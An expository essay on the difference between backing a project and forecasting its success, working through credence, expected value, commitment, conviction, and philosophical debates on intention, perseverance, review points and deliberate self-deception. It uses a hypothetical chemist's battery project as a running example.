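# Believing in a project versus believing it will succeed

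## What is the difference between believing in a project and believing it will succeed?

Believing in a project roughly means backing it, either by putting time, money or reputation into it or by thinking it deserves them. Believing that it will succeed is a forecast. English uses the same verb for both, but people who work on long shots often back a project they expect to fail.

Much of the recent writing on how backing a project and forecasting its success fit together comes from the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and readers that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and tries to reason more accurately about uncertain things. Its members care about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, because they want to be exactly as confident as their information justifies. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) sets this goal for reasoners with limited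 powers in *Well-calibrated probabilities*.

Ines, a hypothetical chemist, wants to build a battery that holds twice as much energy as today's at the same price. She gives the project a 10% chance of working. She works on it full time, has decided to continue for three years, and finds it exciting. Her friends would say without hesitation that she believes in it. If one of them asked her whether it will work, she would say it probably won't.

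### Credence, value, commitment and conviction

Ines's credence is the probability she assigns to a claim, here the claim that the battery will reach its target. In the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Michael Titelbaum places credence among the belief-like attitudes. He writes that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we describe how she takes the world to be and leave out her feelings. People can also take other attitudes to the same claim. In Titelbaum's example, a person may believe that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source, but may also hope, fear or desire that it is, or intend to make it so. Ines hopes that her battery will work and intends to make it work. Neither is a reason to change her 10% credence, except insofar as her efforts change the odds.

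A credence of 10% is well calibrated if the things she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is therefore a property of many forecasts, and testing it on long shots takes a very large number of them. Suppose Ines had ten unrelated projects, each with a true 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten would fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so ten failures would hardly count against her calibration. Fifty failures in a row would count against it, since the chance of that is about 0.5%, but nobody runs fifty three-year projects. She would have to test her calibration on smaller questions (will this sample survive a hundred charging cycles?) and hope that the skill carries over.

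The value she puts on success is separate from her credence that the battery will succeed. Her decision depends on both through expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose she values success at 100 and failure at 0, and her alternative is a safe project with an 80% chance of producing something worth 10 and otherwise nothing. The battery's expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the safe project's is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The battery is therefore the better choice, even though it will probably fail and the safe project will probably succeed. If her credence in the battery fell below 8%, the safe project would be the better choice.

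A large reward for success can affect whether someone should pursue a project, but it isn't evidence that the project will succeed, so it shouldn't make her more confident that it will. Titelbaum discusses Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the reward for believing, if God exists, is so large. Titelbaum answers that even if Pascal was right about the rewards, there seems to be a sense in which the belief would be a mistake for someone whose evidence pointed strongly towards atheism.

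Committing to a plan means firmly deciding to put time, money or reputation into it and not to reconsider at every setback. A person can do the sum above, find that the battery comes out ahead, and still not commit. *Belief 'In' and Belief 'That'*, by the philosopher H. H. Price, compares Columbus with the geographers of 1492 who may also have accepted that there was a westerly sea route to the Indies. Unlike them, Columbus was willing to risk his life on the route. Price attributes this difference to Columbus's trust in the route, in addition to the belief they shared.

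One could object that Columbus was simply more confident. In an example from Titelbaum, a physicist believes both that fusion is viable and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes several times a day but would not bet it on fusion, and the natural explanation is that she is more confident of the brakes. So what people are willing to risk is some evidence of their credence, but only if they stand to gain and lose the same things. Price does not say how confident each party was or what each would have gained from the voyage. Ines's case is clearer because her credence is given. A colleague could agree on the 10% and on how much a better battery would be worth, and still stay in her own laboratory.

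That leaves conviction, the feeling of certainty or drive. Nate Soares's essay *Conviction without self-deception* compares two swimmers about to start a ten-person race. One knows she has a 17% chance of winning. The other has ignored the odds and worked himself up until he is certain he will win. Soares argues that the second swimmer has a mental stance, which might include a faster heartbeat, a tingling, and single-minded thoughts. These aren't claims about the world, so they can't be true or false, and the first swimmer could in principle have them all while still putting her chance at 17%.

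Not everyone uses "conviction" the way Soares does. Paul Silva's *On Believing and Being Convinced* treats it as a belief-like state that comes in degrees, and according to Jon Cameron's summary of Price's lectures, *Belief*, Price analyses "complete conviction" as the highest degree of belief. In their vocabulary, a researcher with total conviction and a credence of 10% would be contradicting herself, but in Soares's she feels good about a project that will probably fail, whether or not it is worth attempting.

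Each of the four can change without the others. If a similar project elsewhere fails, Ines may lower her credence in success from 10% to 9% and change nothing else. If a competitor brings out an equally good battery next month, her own success becomes worth less but no less likely. An illness in the family could cut her to half time without changing her opinion of the chemistry, and her excitement may fade in a dull February while she keeps coming to work. The four are still related, since credence and value together make up most of her reason for committing, and the excitement presumably makes the long days easier.

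### One verb for all four

Ordinary speech blurs the difference because "believe" can express a prediction, a value or a commitment. "I believe the money will run out in June" says what the speaker thinks is likely to happen. "I believe in equal pay" mostly expresses what the speaker values, and people could sincerely say it when no country practised it. "I believe in this novel I'm writing" expresses a commitment that has to last even when the writing goes badly. When a captain tells her team "I believe we will win", the sentence has the grammar of a forecast, but the team wouldn't expect her to give a percentage. She is expressing conviction and trying to pass it on. "I believe in you" can mean several of these things at once. Said before a race, it may mean that the speaker thinks you can win, or that she will stand by you whether or not you do.

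Anna Salamon's essay *Believing In* gives an example of how the two get confused. At an early test session of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She wanted predictions, so that the group could compare a world where each was true with a world where it was false. The volunteers wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". At the time, Salamon thought they had misunderstood what a belief is. She later decided they were naming something different but legitimate, a project that a person invests in or judges worth investing in.

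The word "in" doesn't reliably show whether someone is supporting a project or predicting its success. Price points out that believing in fairies is only believing that they exist, and he separates this factual sense of "believe in" from an evaluative sense that involves esteem or trust. Salamon notes that people often say "I believe it takes a village to raise a child", which has no "in", to announce support for a political project. A better test is to ask what odds the speaker would accept. Someone who has just made a forecast can answer, though they may need to think about it, while someone who has just said they believe in kindness will wonder what the question means.

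Price thought that many scientists believed in quantum theory in its early days, even though they knew it contained unresolved paradoxes and so could not believe it was entirely correct. They used it constantly and urged it on others because it let them find things out. This is close to what Ines's friends mean about her, except that the physicists already had a tool that worked, while she has only the prospect of one.

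### Four ways of judging the odds

The distinction between the inside and outside views is often confused with this one, but it concerns only how likely someone thinks a project is to succeed. A person taking the inside view reasons about the project's particulars, while a person taking the outside view asks how often similar projects have succeeded. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* gives the example of someone who can do 20% of a job each day and expects to finish in five days, until he recalls that he has finished every previous job just before the deadline, which this time is thirty days away.

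The best-known case is a real one that Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s, he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of steady progress, each member wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared from the same point. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He rated their team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's.

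An inside view doesn't have to be optimistic by definition, although *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blames it for overly optimistic forecasts in general. For example, an engineer who has seen a crack in a bridge's weld will rate that bridge well below the average bridge.

People have since used "outside view" and "inside view" to mean much more than this. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed from memory the things he had heard people call by each name. The "outside view" list included extrapolating a trend, deferring to surveys of experts and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. The "inside view" list included having a detailed causal model, but also deferring to the few people one trusts most. One forecasting model was on both lists. He had the impression that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" still involved a class of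 similar cases, and he proposed that people drop both terms and name the method they actually used.

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* points out that people also use "inside view" for what they conclude by their own reasoning and "outside view" for what they conclude after allowing for the fact that others disagree. Clearer terms for these are "independent impression" and "all-things-considered credence". An independent impression is what a person would believe if she gave no weight to the mere fact that others agree or disagree, though she may still use their arguments. An all-things-considered credence is what she believes after also weighing outside views and other people's judgements. In Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a speaker gives the same claim a credence of 0.8 on his own reasoning and 0.6 after accounting for his peers' views.

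Ines might work through the chemistry step by step and estimate a 30% chance of success. One in twenty of the comparable battery ideas she can find records of worked, which suggests 5%. Weighing the two estimates by herself, she would say 15%. She then learns that several people whose judgement she respects would put it nearer 5%, and she settles on 10%. Her independent impression, the 15%, already includes an outside view, so the two pairs of terms are not interchangeable.

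| Term | What it answers | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Attitudes to the project* | | |
| Credence | How likely is success? | 10% |
| Value | How good would success be? | 100, against 10 for the safe project |
| Commitment | What has she settled on putting in? | Three years, full time |
| Conviction | How does it feel? | Exciting |
| *Ways of judging the odds* | | |
| Inside view | What do the particulars suggest? | 30% |
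| Outside view | How often do similar projects succeed? | 5% |
| Independent impression | What would she think, setting aside the fact that others agree or disagree? | 15% |
| All-things-considered credence | What does she think after weighing everything? | 10% |

Every answer in the lower half is a probability, so excitement doesn't belong there. A researcher who reports "inside-view excitement" about an agenda has mixed the two distinctions. She may mean that she would estimate a 30% chance of success from the details alone, that thinking about the details makes her want to get to work, or that success would matter enormously. Her listeners have to guess which she means, and if they turn her excitement into a probability, it may well be far above 30%.

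### Two questions

Calculating expected value only partly settles whether the four attitudes can reasonably differ as much as they do in Ines. Expected value can justify starting a project that will probably fail. It is less clear that it can justify carrying on without reconsidering the decision at every setback. It is also less clear that anyone can sincerely intend a result she does not expect.

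The other question is psychological, and asks whether people can keep the two attitudes separate or whether commitment affects the forecast and the forecast affects the effort. After hearing Fox's terrible forecast, Kahneman's team talked for a few minutes and carried on as though nothing had happened. The book took eight more years, and the Ministry of Education never used it. By Kahneman's account, none of them would have chosen to spend six more years on a project with a 40% chance of failure, and they never decided that the textbook was worth those odds. From the outside, though, their persistence might look like the separation that Ines manages, which shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has achieved it. Salamon thinks that a person can invest wholeheartedly and predict soberly at the same time, but she bases this on her own practice and that of a few acquaintances, and says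 that she could use information from more people.

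## Must someone who commits to a plan believe that it will work?

By the standard of expected value, someone can reasonably commit to a plan without believing that it will work, as Ines did when she chose the battery over the safe project. Suppose she considers another project that also has a 10% chance of working, costs 10, and pays 200 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10, so it is worth starting if she can afford to lose 10. Any credence above 5% would be enough, since 5% of 200 is 10.

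The project is worth more if she can find out early that it is doomed. Suppose she first spends 2 on a test that every workable project passes and two thirds of doomed projects fail. She spends the other 8 only if the project passes. Out of 100 such projects, the 10 that would work all pass, and so do 30 of the 90 that wouldn't, so the chance of success after a pass is 10 in 40, or 25%.

| What happens | Chance | Net result |
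|---|---|---|
| The project passes the test and works | 10% | +190 |
| The project passes the test and fails later | 30% | −10 |
| The project fails the test and she stops | 60% | −2 |

The expected value is now 19 − 3 − 1.2 = 14.8, although the project is no more likely to succeed than before. The extra 4.8 comes from the 8 she saves in the 60% of cases where she stops. If she is so devoted to the project that she carries on after a failed test, the expected value falls back to 10. Being ready to stop also lets her take on projects that are less likely to succeed. If she had to pay the whole 10 at the start, the project would be worth starting only if her credence in success were above 5%. If she can pay in stages, it is worth starting above about 2.4%.

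She needs an accurate credence to stop at the right time. Real tests make mistakes in both directions, so suppose this one also fails one workable project in ten. If she started at 10% and the project fails the test, she should now put the chance of success at about 1.6%. Finishing then has an expected value of 3.3, less than the remaining cost of 8, so she should stop. A colleague who started at 30% because she loves the project would correctly update to 6% after the same result. She would value finishing at 12 and spend the 8. If 10% was the right starting point, her persistence costs her about 2.9 per project on average, even though she interpreted the test correctly.

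### Founders who expected to fail

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef uses company founders as examples to argue that people can take on long shots without overestimating their chances. According to one reader's notes on the book, Elon Musk put the chance of success at around 10% for both SpaceX and Tesla, and Jeff Bezos told investors that Amazon had a 30% chance. By this account, they went ahead because success would be worth so much.

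Bezos has confirmed something close to his figure. In an interview quoted in Fortune (2026), he recalls telling people there was a 70% chance they would lose their investment, and says the real odds were, if anything, worse. A company can fall short of its founder's hopes and still pay back its first investors, so this isn't quite the same as giving Amazon a 30% chance of success. According to a profile by the Academy of Achievement, his parents still invested $300,000, a large part of their savings.

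Musk's 10% figure is second-hand, and his record of predictions gives little reason to trust it. Clearer Thinking, a website that offers tools for better reasoning, checked 43 of his predictions that had dates attached and found that only about 16% came true on time. Still, someone could be bad at predicting deadlines and sensible about a rocket company's odds of success.

Both men also succeeded, and people rarely interview founders who gave themselves a 10% chance and then went bankrupt. So we can't learn from these stories whether sober founders do better or worse than deluded ones. But the Bezos case shows that someone can warn investors that they will probably lose their money and still build the company.

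### Does intending to do something require believing that one will?

Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and J. David Velleman have defended versions of the view that a person who intends to do something must believe she will do it. One attraction of the view is that people announce their intentions as predictions. It would be odd to say "I'm going to fly to Chicago tonight, but I don't believe I will." Another is that it explains why plans have to be consistent. Someone who intends to fly to Chicago tonight can accept a dinner invitation there but must turn down one in New York. Velleman asks why she should bother to be consistent if she can intend things without believing they will happen, since planning both the flight and the New York dinner would give her a better chance of doing at least one thing she intended.

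Donald Davidson gave the standard counterexample. A man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies, but he has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If the tenth copy turns out legible, he made it intentionally, and it is hard to see how he could have done so without intending to. The example comes from a 1978 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). In the book's introduction, Davidson admits that he had expected intending to be simple to explain but found it harder than anything else he tried to explain about intention.

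A defender of the belief view can reply that the man only intends to try, and he certainly believes that he is trying. But "trying" can mean very little. The philosopher Sarah Paul points out that a girl who hopes to become a lawyer could count as trying because she once watched a courtroom drama for tips. One could instead say that people intend only the steps they are confident of taking. Paul argues that this ignores the actions that a goal rules out. Suppose Ines intended only to run the experiments she is sure she can run. She could then consistently sign a contract that allowed all of them but barred her from using the one electrolyte that the finished battery needs. Obviously she shouldn't sign, and the best explanation is that she intends to make the battery.

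Michael Bratman sides with Davidson. Richard Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, objects that this view leaves unclear how intentions help people coordinate and why they have to be consistent with one another. Bratman's idea of "acceptance in a context" may help answer this objection. Someone accepts a claim in a context when they take it for granted in making certain plans, for practical reasons, however likely they think it is to be true. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, illustrate acceptance with a two-storey ladder. Someone may believe that the ladder is sound but plan as though it might not be, because a fall would be so bad.

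Ines does something similar when she orders a furnace for the second year of her project. The furnace takes eight months to arrive, so she plans as though the first year's experiments will have worked, but she doesn't assume this when she decides whether to pay into her pension.

Morton and Paul doubt that acceptance can justify persevering. If Ines carried on for years acting as though success were likely, while believing it wasn't, she would be like someone climbing a ladder she believes is broken. They also dislike the idea of keeping "two sets of books" on one question. They are right about the decision to continue, which Ines should base on her 10% estimate. They allow that it might be reasonable to accept an improbable claim if being right about it would matter enormously. But then the expected value already gives her a reason to carry on, so she doesn't need to pretend. Their objection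 doesn't apply to ordering the furnace, because she does that after deciding to spend the year on the battery.

In the abstracts in his *Bibliography*, Holton says philosophers ask how intention relates to all-out belief when they should ask about partial belief. He concludes that the main links between intention and belief are norms, not part of what an intention is. According to Carl Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton holds that someone who intends to do something need at most regard both doing it and failing to do it as live possibilities. Ines can meet this condition while giving her project a 10% chance of success.

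Holton also proposes that there are partial intentions, where a person partially intends something if it is one of several alternatives she is pursuing for the same end. His example is a man with a fallen tree on his drive, who plans to lever it off with a crowbar, then try a chainsaw, then drag it with his car, and finally pay a removal firm. Holton would say that the man partially intends each of these. Ginet thinks ordinary intentions are enough to describe him, because he intends to lever the tree off, to use the chainsaw if that doesn't work, and so on.

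Ginet's description seems simpler, but even in Holton's sense, a partial intention isn't half-hearted and doesn't depend on the odds. If Ines were developing two electrolytes for the same battery, she would partially intend to succeed with each, even if she were very confident about one. With only one electrolyte and a 10% chance of success, her intention isn't partial. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* defends a different kind of partial intention, which comes in degrees that follow the laws of probability. Someone's degree of intention is the extent to which they have the dispositions of a person who fully intends the thing. Ines has arranged three years of her life around the battery, so she would seem to have most of those dispositions.

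### "I will do my part" and "it will work"

Berislav Marušić defends a view closer to Velleman's. As Morton and Paul describe it, someone who resolves to run a marathon without believing that he will run it is insincere. He may know that many people who make this resolution never reach the starting line, but Marušić thinks he should treat that as a reason to train properly, not as a basis for predicting that he will fail. The view applies only to things that are up to him, meaning things he will do as long as he keeps trying.

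Very little research is up to the researcher in that sense. A student starting a PhD, to use Morton and Paul's example, can't yet know whether effort will be enough. In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) replies that things can be up to someone to a greater or lesser extent. He compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine, supposing that their chances are similar. It is easy to imagine that the student is being reasonable, but hard to imagine that the gambler is. Marušić argues that this is because her efforts make a decisive difference to whether the journal accepts the paper, while the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot. So she may see her future differently than an impartial observer would, but only to the extent that it is up to her.

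Unlike the gambler, a student who learns from each rejection has better odds on the next attempt. An observer who knew this about her could raise his forecast too. The comparison therefore makes it hard to tell how much of her reasonable optimism comes from her freedom and how much comes from facts about her that anyone could use.

Most of the dispute goes away once "I will do my part" and "it will work" are separate predictions. Ines might be 95% sure that she will put in her three years. She gives the battery a 10.5% chance if she does and no chance if she doesn't, so her overall credence is 0.95 × 10.5%, or about 10%. If she thought she was as likely to leave as to stay, her overall credence would be about 5%. Her resolve matters to the forecast because it makes her more likely to do the work. It tells her nothing about whether the chemistry is sound. (Confidence can sometimes improve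 a performance directly, but that is a separate question.)

The belief view is plausible about Ines's own part in the project. If she told her laboratory that she was committed to the battery but would probably leave by Christmas, her colleagues would be right to doubt her commitment. The view also explains most of the coordination that worried Velleman and Holton. Her colleagues can schedule experiments around her because they expect her to be there, whether or not they expect the battery to work. But a carmaker would be making a terrible mistake if it designed next year's model around the battery because Ines was so committed to it. Davidson's man can likewise be sure that he will press hard but unsure whether the tenth copy will be legible.

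The distinction doesn't help with plans in which doing one's part is the whole task. When a man resolves to give up smoking, for example, his success depends only on what he does. Marušić thinks he should believe that he will quit, even if most people who try don't. Morton and Paul think he should count his earlier relapses as evidence about what he will do this time. A researcher who doubts that she will persist has to take a side in that argument, but we don't have to take one to say that Ines can commit to a battery that probably won't work.

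In later solo work, Paul defends commitments that leave success an open question. Her main example, loosely based on the US Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor, is a girl from the Bronx who organises her youth around becoming a federal judge. When people ask whether she will become one, she sincerely answers that she doesn't know. Paul thinks someone in the girl's position should believe neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail. Ines is a harder case, because she says the battery probably won't work. Still, a person can say "probably not" without treating the matter as settled. Paul also mentions a political activist who is devoted to ending racial discrimination but considers the chance of success vanishingly small. She doesn't think his low expectations weaken his commitment.

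Her best argument for this agnosticism is that people pursuing difficult goals need backup plans. Someone who fully believed she would succeed would have little reason to prepare much for failure. Suppose Ines could spend 1 on keeping up her teaching qualifications, which would make failure 3 less bad. At a 90% chance of failure, this is worth 2.7 to her, so she should do it. If she were certain of success, it would look like a waste. Even with a backup, the battery is more than one option among others, because she has to take active steps towards making it, whereas she only has to keep the teaching job possible.

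### Does commitment have to blunt the evidence?

A more difficult objection is that refusing to reconsider a plan at every setback must distort the forecast of whether it will work. If Ines gets bad news and carries on as before, she may seem to be giving the news too little weight.

Morton and Paul think the answer is roughly yes, and that such a belief can be reasonable. They think people often abandon difficult goals because they lose confidence, not because they give in to temptation. Someone who switched whenever another option looked slightly better would rarely finish a PhD, or keep a marriage going through a bad year. They therefore argue that committing to a goal should raise a person's "evidential threshold", the strength of new evidence she needs before she changes her mind about her chances. A student choosing between English, physics and political science can rule out English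 after one disastrous grade. Once she has chosen physics, it should take much more than one bad exam to convince her that she isn't good enough.

They think the exam should affect how she studies, and that if the bad results keep coming, she will at some point sharply lower her expectations. They defend the higher threshold by arguing that evidence about distant goals often allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Within that range, they think, a person may use the standard that helps her persevere. The range doesn't include delusion. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't make it reasonable to expect a world-class running career by resolving to have one.

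The higher threshold applies only to evidence that arrives after the commitment. Marušić points out the awkward consequence that the less someone looks into a project beforehand, the more room she has to be optimistic later. He also asks what she could say to a bookmaker who takes bets on her project and agrees with her about the evidence. She can't offer her own commitment as a reason to expect success.

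Both objections are especially damaging if her expectation is a credence. Outright belief may well need a threshold, because at some point a person has to stop believing. But a credence can move from 60% to 55% after one bad exam, and keeping it at 60% seems hard to justify. Morton and Paul prefer to state their view for outright belief and don't work out the details for credences. In the staged project, someone whose commitment led her to discount the failed test would lose the whole 4.8.

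She can usually persevere without discounting any setbacks. After she has spent 2 and passed the test, she has 8 left to spend on a chance of winning 200. She should continue as long as that chance is above 4%, unless she has a better use for the 8. Her credence that she will win is 25%. Even if she gives a run of bad weeks full weight and her credence falls to 18% and then to 12%, she should still continue.

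This doesn't work as well when she is close to the threshold for quitting. If her credence is about 5% and varies with her mood, and she reconsiders every evening whether to quit, she will quit on the first bad evening. Morton and Paul are right to worry about that. But if each evening's estimate mostly reflects how tired she is, she should decide less often and use an average of many estimates. Her tiredness on bad evenings is not a reason to raise that average.

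### Setting review points in advance

Bratman's theory of commitment already allows for deciding less often. Morton and Paul report that he recommends a habit of not reconsidering a plan unless a significant problem arises with it. But when the stakes are high and there is an easy opportunity to think calmly, he favours reconsidering from time to time.

Holton gives a reason not to reconsider a resolution while tempted to abandon it. In his summary of "Rational Resolve", he says that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. Someone who reopens the question while tempted may sincerely conclude that giving up is best. He argues that it can be rational not to reopen it. According to Ginet, Holton thinks it reasonable to have a general habit of not reconsidering a resolution without new relevant information. This suits a dieter, but research constantly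 produces new relevant information, so Ines would still be reconsidering every week.

She could instead choose her review points when she commits. She might plan to review the project after the first fifty test cells, and again after twelve and twenty-four months, and write down which results would make her stop. Between reviews, she records what happens and updates her credence, but doesn't consider quitting. At each review, she compares what finishing is worth, given her current credence, with what it will require and with the best alternative. If a result showed that the battery was physically impossible, she would hold the review early.

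Money Ines has already spent doesn't count, so the credence she needs falls as the project goes on. In the staged example, it is 4% when 8 remains to be spent and 1% when 2 remains. She can be right to finish a project at odds that would not have justified starting it. A review can go badly wrong here, because a researcher who always thinks she is two months from the end will always find a reason to continue. Kahneman's textbook team badly underestimated how long they had left, so Ines should use an outside view for the remaining cost as well as for the chance of success.

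A commitment with exit dates can still be a real commitment. If a real commitment had to survive any result, only people who would carry on after a proof of impossibility would have one. Review points also preserve much of what Marušić values in a gritty person. He describes losing grit as starting to ask "what are my chances of succeeding anyway?" when one could be thinking about what to do next. Ines would ask about her chances on three days in three years, and on the other days she could think about why the cathode keeps cracking.

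A stopping rule can still fail if she finds reasons to ignore it. If all fifty cells die, she may blame a bad batch of electrolyte, and sometimes she will be right. Writing the rule down beforehand makes it harder to ignore, and so does giving a copy to a colleague who doesn't care about the battery.

No general rule settles how long she should wait. The New Rambler Review's *There's Grit, and Then There's True Grit* observes that nobody can follow the rule "never give up, except when giving up is best", and that the right time to quit depends on the situation. It depends partly on how much failure would harm the person. Morton and Paul describe a low-income student who stays in a class he could have dropped, and fails it. He could lose his funding because of the failing grade, and with no parents able to help, he might have to leave college. For a richer student, the same grade would be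 a small setback. The poorer student needs to review his chances before the last day for dropping the class, even if it comes only a few weeks into the term.

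## Does believing in success make success more likely?

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, imagined a climber in the Alps who can get off a ledge only by making a dangerous leap. He has never jumped that far, so he has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, his feet will be steady and he may well land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is tired and trembling, and then miss his foothold. James concluded in 1882 that in such cases it is wise "to believe what one desires", because the belief helps make itself true.

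If research works the same way, Ines's accurate forecast that her battery will probably fail makes it less likely to work. An equally skilled chemist who overestimated the odds would have a better chance, so Ines would have a reason to let her commitment change her forecast.

James's climber has no choice but to jump. Newser's *Study: Optimism Is Overrated* (2015) quotes the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney, who asks whether we would want a person standing at a crevasse to be optimistic about getting across or accurate. That depends on whether the person has another option. Suppose the leap succeeds 60% of the time for a confident climber and 40% of the time for a frightened one, while waiting for a rescue party succeeds 65% of the time. A climber who is certain he will make the leap will jump, which leaves his chance of survival 5 percentage points lower than if he had waited. If no rescue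 party is coming, he has to jump whatever he believes, so certainty can't lead him to a worse choice, and it makes his chance of survival 20 percentage points higher than if he were frightened.

### A belief that changes its own odds

Suppose a founder's chance of success depends partly on how likely she thinks success is. If b is her belief, let her chance be

p(b) = 0.05 + 0.1b.

Suppose a founder has a 5% chance of success if she is sure she will fail and a 15% chance if she is sure she will succeed, and her chance rises linearly with her belief in between. Her belief, b, is accurate only if it equals the chance it produces, so b = 0.05 + 0.1b, which makes b about 5.6%. If success is worth 100 to her and failure nothing, the company's expected value is about 5.6 when her belief is accurate and 15 when she is sure of success, a difference of about 9.4.

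She can't keep the extra 9.4 percentage points if she is honest with herself. If she starts out certain and knows the formula, she will work out that her chance is only 15%. Believing 15% lowers her chance to 6.5%, and believing 6.5% lowers it to 5.65%. Each correction brings her closer to 5.6%.

Certainty can also hurt a founder. A founder who is certain of success thinks her company is worth 100 when it is worth 15, so she would turn down a job worth 50. An accurate founder would take the job and end up 35 better off. But if the best job were worth only 8, and the accurate founder's company were worth even less, she would take the job and end up 7 worse off than the certain founder.

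Certainty also makes it harder to stop. In the staged project that Ines considered, which pays 200 and has an early test, carrying on after a failed test lowers the expected value by 4.8. If certainty would make her ignore the test, it would have to raise her chance of success from 10% to more than 12.4% to make up for that loss, which is possible.

With the straight line above, only one belief confirms itself. With an S-shaped curve, several can. Take

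p(b) = 0.1 + 0.8(3b² − 2b³).

On this curve, extra confidence changes the chance of success very little for someone who is almost sure of success or failure, and a lot for someone in the middle. A founder who puts her chance at about 15%, 50% or about 85% is correct. The 50% belief is unstable, though. A founder who believes her chance is 55% has a 56% chance, and if she keeps correcting her belief to match her actual chance, it will rise to about 85%, while a belief that starts at 45% will fall to about 15%.

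The founder can use evidence about the product and the market to work out the curve, but not to choose between believing 15% and believing 85%, since either belief is accurate once she holds it. She should obviously prefer 85%, and here James's advice is sound. Following it doesn't require self-deception, but she can't get from 15% to 85% by small honest corrections, because they would bring her back to 15%.

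Two different levels of belief can both be self-confirming only if, between them, each extra percentage point of belief adds on average a full percentage point to the chance of success. An effect this strong is plausible for a bank that will survive only if its depositors expect it to. It is much less plausible for Ines, because her belief doesn't change how her electrolyte behaves.

### Choosing to be biased

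In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't sensibly choose to deceive themselves. "Doublethink" is George Orwell's word for accepting two contradictory beliefs and forgetting that one has done so. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this on purpose, since nobody can decide to believe that the sky is green. He also argues that nobody can weigh the harms of a bias without first knowing the truth. A driver who overrates his skill, for example, will worry less but may not bother with a seat belt. To know whether worrying less is worth the added risk, he has to know how well he really drives, and then he can no longer be ignorant of it.

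The founder has the same problem. Whether certainty would help her depends on her real odds and her alternatives, and she can't compare these without an accurate estimate. Studies of other founders might tell her how much confidence helps, but the harm would still depend on her own case. A better solution would be to work out the odds first and forget them later, though Yudkowsky thinks that she couldn't forget on purpose.

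At least one person reports doing something close to this. LessWrong's *a dialogue on doublethink*, by a writer named Brienne, describes looking up the real time of a deadline or flight, shifting the felt time earlier, and then forgetting the real one. Brienne would turn up for a 2:00 flight and be surprised that it left at 2:30. Brienne took about three months to notice the pattern, and arrived early for about three years. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it suggests that Yudkowsky was too confident that people can't do it. It is also an unusually safe case, because being wrong mostly meant some extra waiting.

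Some founders on LessWrong said they were deliberately overrating their start-ups' chances, and others advised them against it. One commenter argued that nobody would ever start a company if they believed the usual failure rate applied to them. Jeff Bezos is a counterexample, because he warned Amazon's first investors that they would probably lose their money.

The commenter's more interesting argument was that what people think intellectually has little effect on what they do. Someone who doesn't believe in ghosts may still lie awake in a supposedly haunted house. Similarly, a founder's willingness to phone another customer depends on what she pictures happening on the call, not on the probability of success she would write down. This is probably partly true, but it supports separating belief in a project from belief that it will succeed, because if her written estimate has little effect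 on what she does, she loses little by making it accurate.

Anna Salamon's *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* argues that people act better, as well as think better, when the parts of their minds are less cut off from one another. It prompted a similar argument about golf. A critic claimed that a golfer plays best if he anticipates a hole-in-one on every shot, and that he has to shut out the knowledge that this is unlikely. Salamon replied that he can picture the perfect shot and aim at it with all his attention without predicting it. If he really predicted it, he would bet large sums on it and be shocked when he missed. Another commenter, who used to shoot for a county pistol team, said that his beliefs about whether he would hit the target played no part in his aiming.

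The critic was right that a golfer shouldn't think about percentages in the middle of his swing. But ignoring a fact for two seconds is different from believing the opposite. If a lake in front of the hole is too wide to hit across, he needs to remember that when he chooses his shot.

### Lying to one's own intuitions

Nate Soares went further in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), which defends deliberate inconsistency as a way to get more done. He argues that people don't directly control their motivation, so they sometimes have to trick themselves into feeling motivated. He recommends keeping some false beliefs in mental compartments and using them when they are helpful. For example, he thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea that another human had understood. Inside a compartment, he treated this as certain, and found that this helped when he was far out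 of his depth.

Soares also describes a riskier technique, in which a person's gut feelings are wrong all the time and only their considered opinion is right. He was doing research on how to make advanced AI safe. His considered opinion was that AI was one danger among several and that it was decades away. But he had trained his gut to feel that there were only 15 years left, because this made him work much harder.

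Soares wanted this feeling because of an argument about specialisation. Suppose the world should spend 30% of its effort on one problem and 25% on another. It is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on the first problem full time than for every researcher to give it 30% of their time. Someone who specialises in the first problem therefore has to ignore a problem that is almost as important, which Soares found intuitively hard to accept. He felt that the false deadline raised his effort to the level his calculations already justified.

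He warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and didn't recommend it to others. He later added a note disowning the post and saying that people can get all the same benefits without making their beliefs less accurate. He argues the same in *Conviction without self-deception*.

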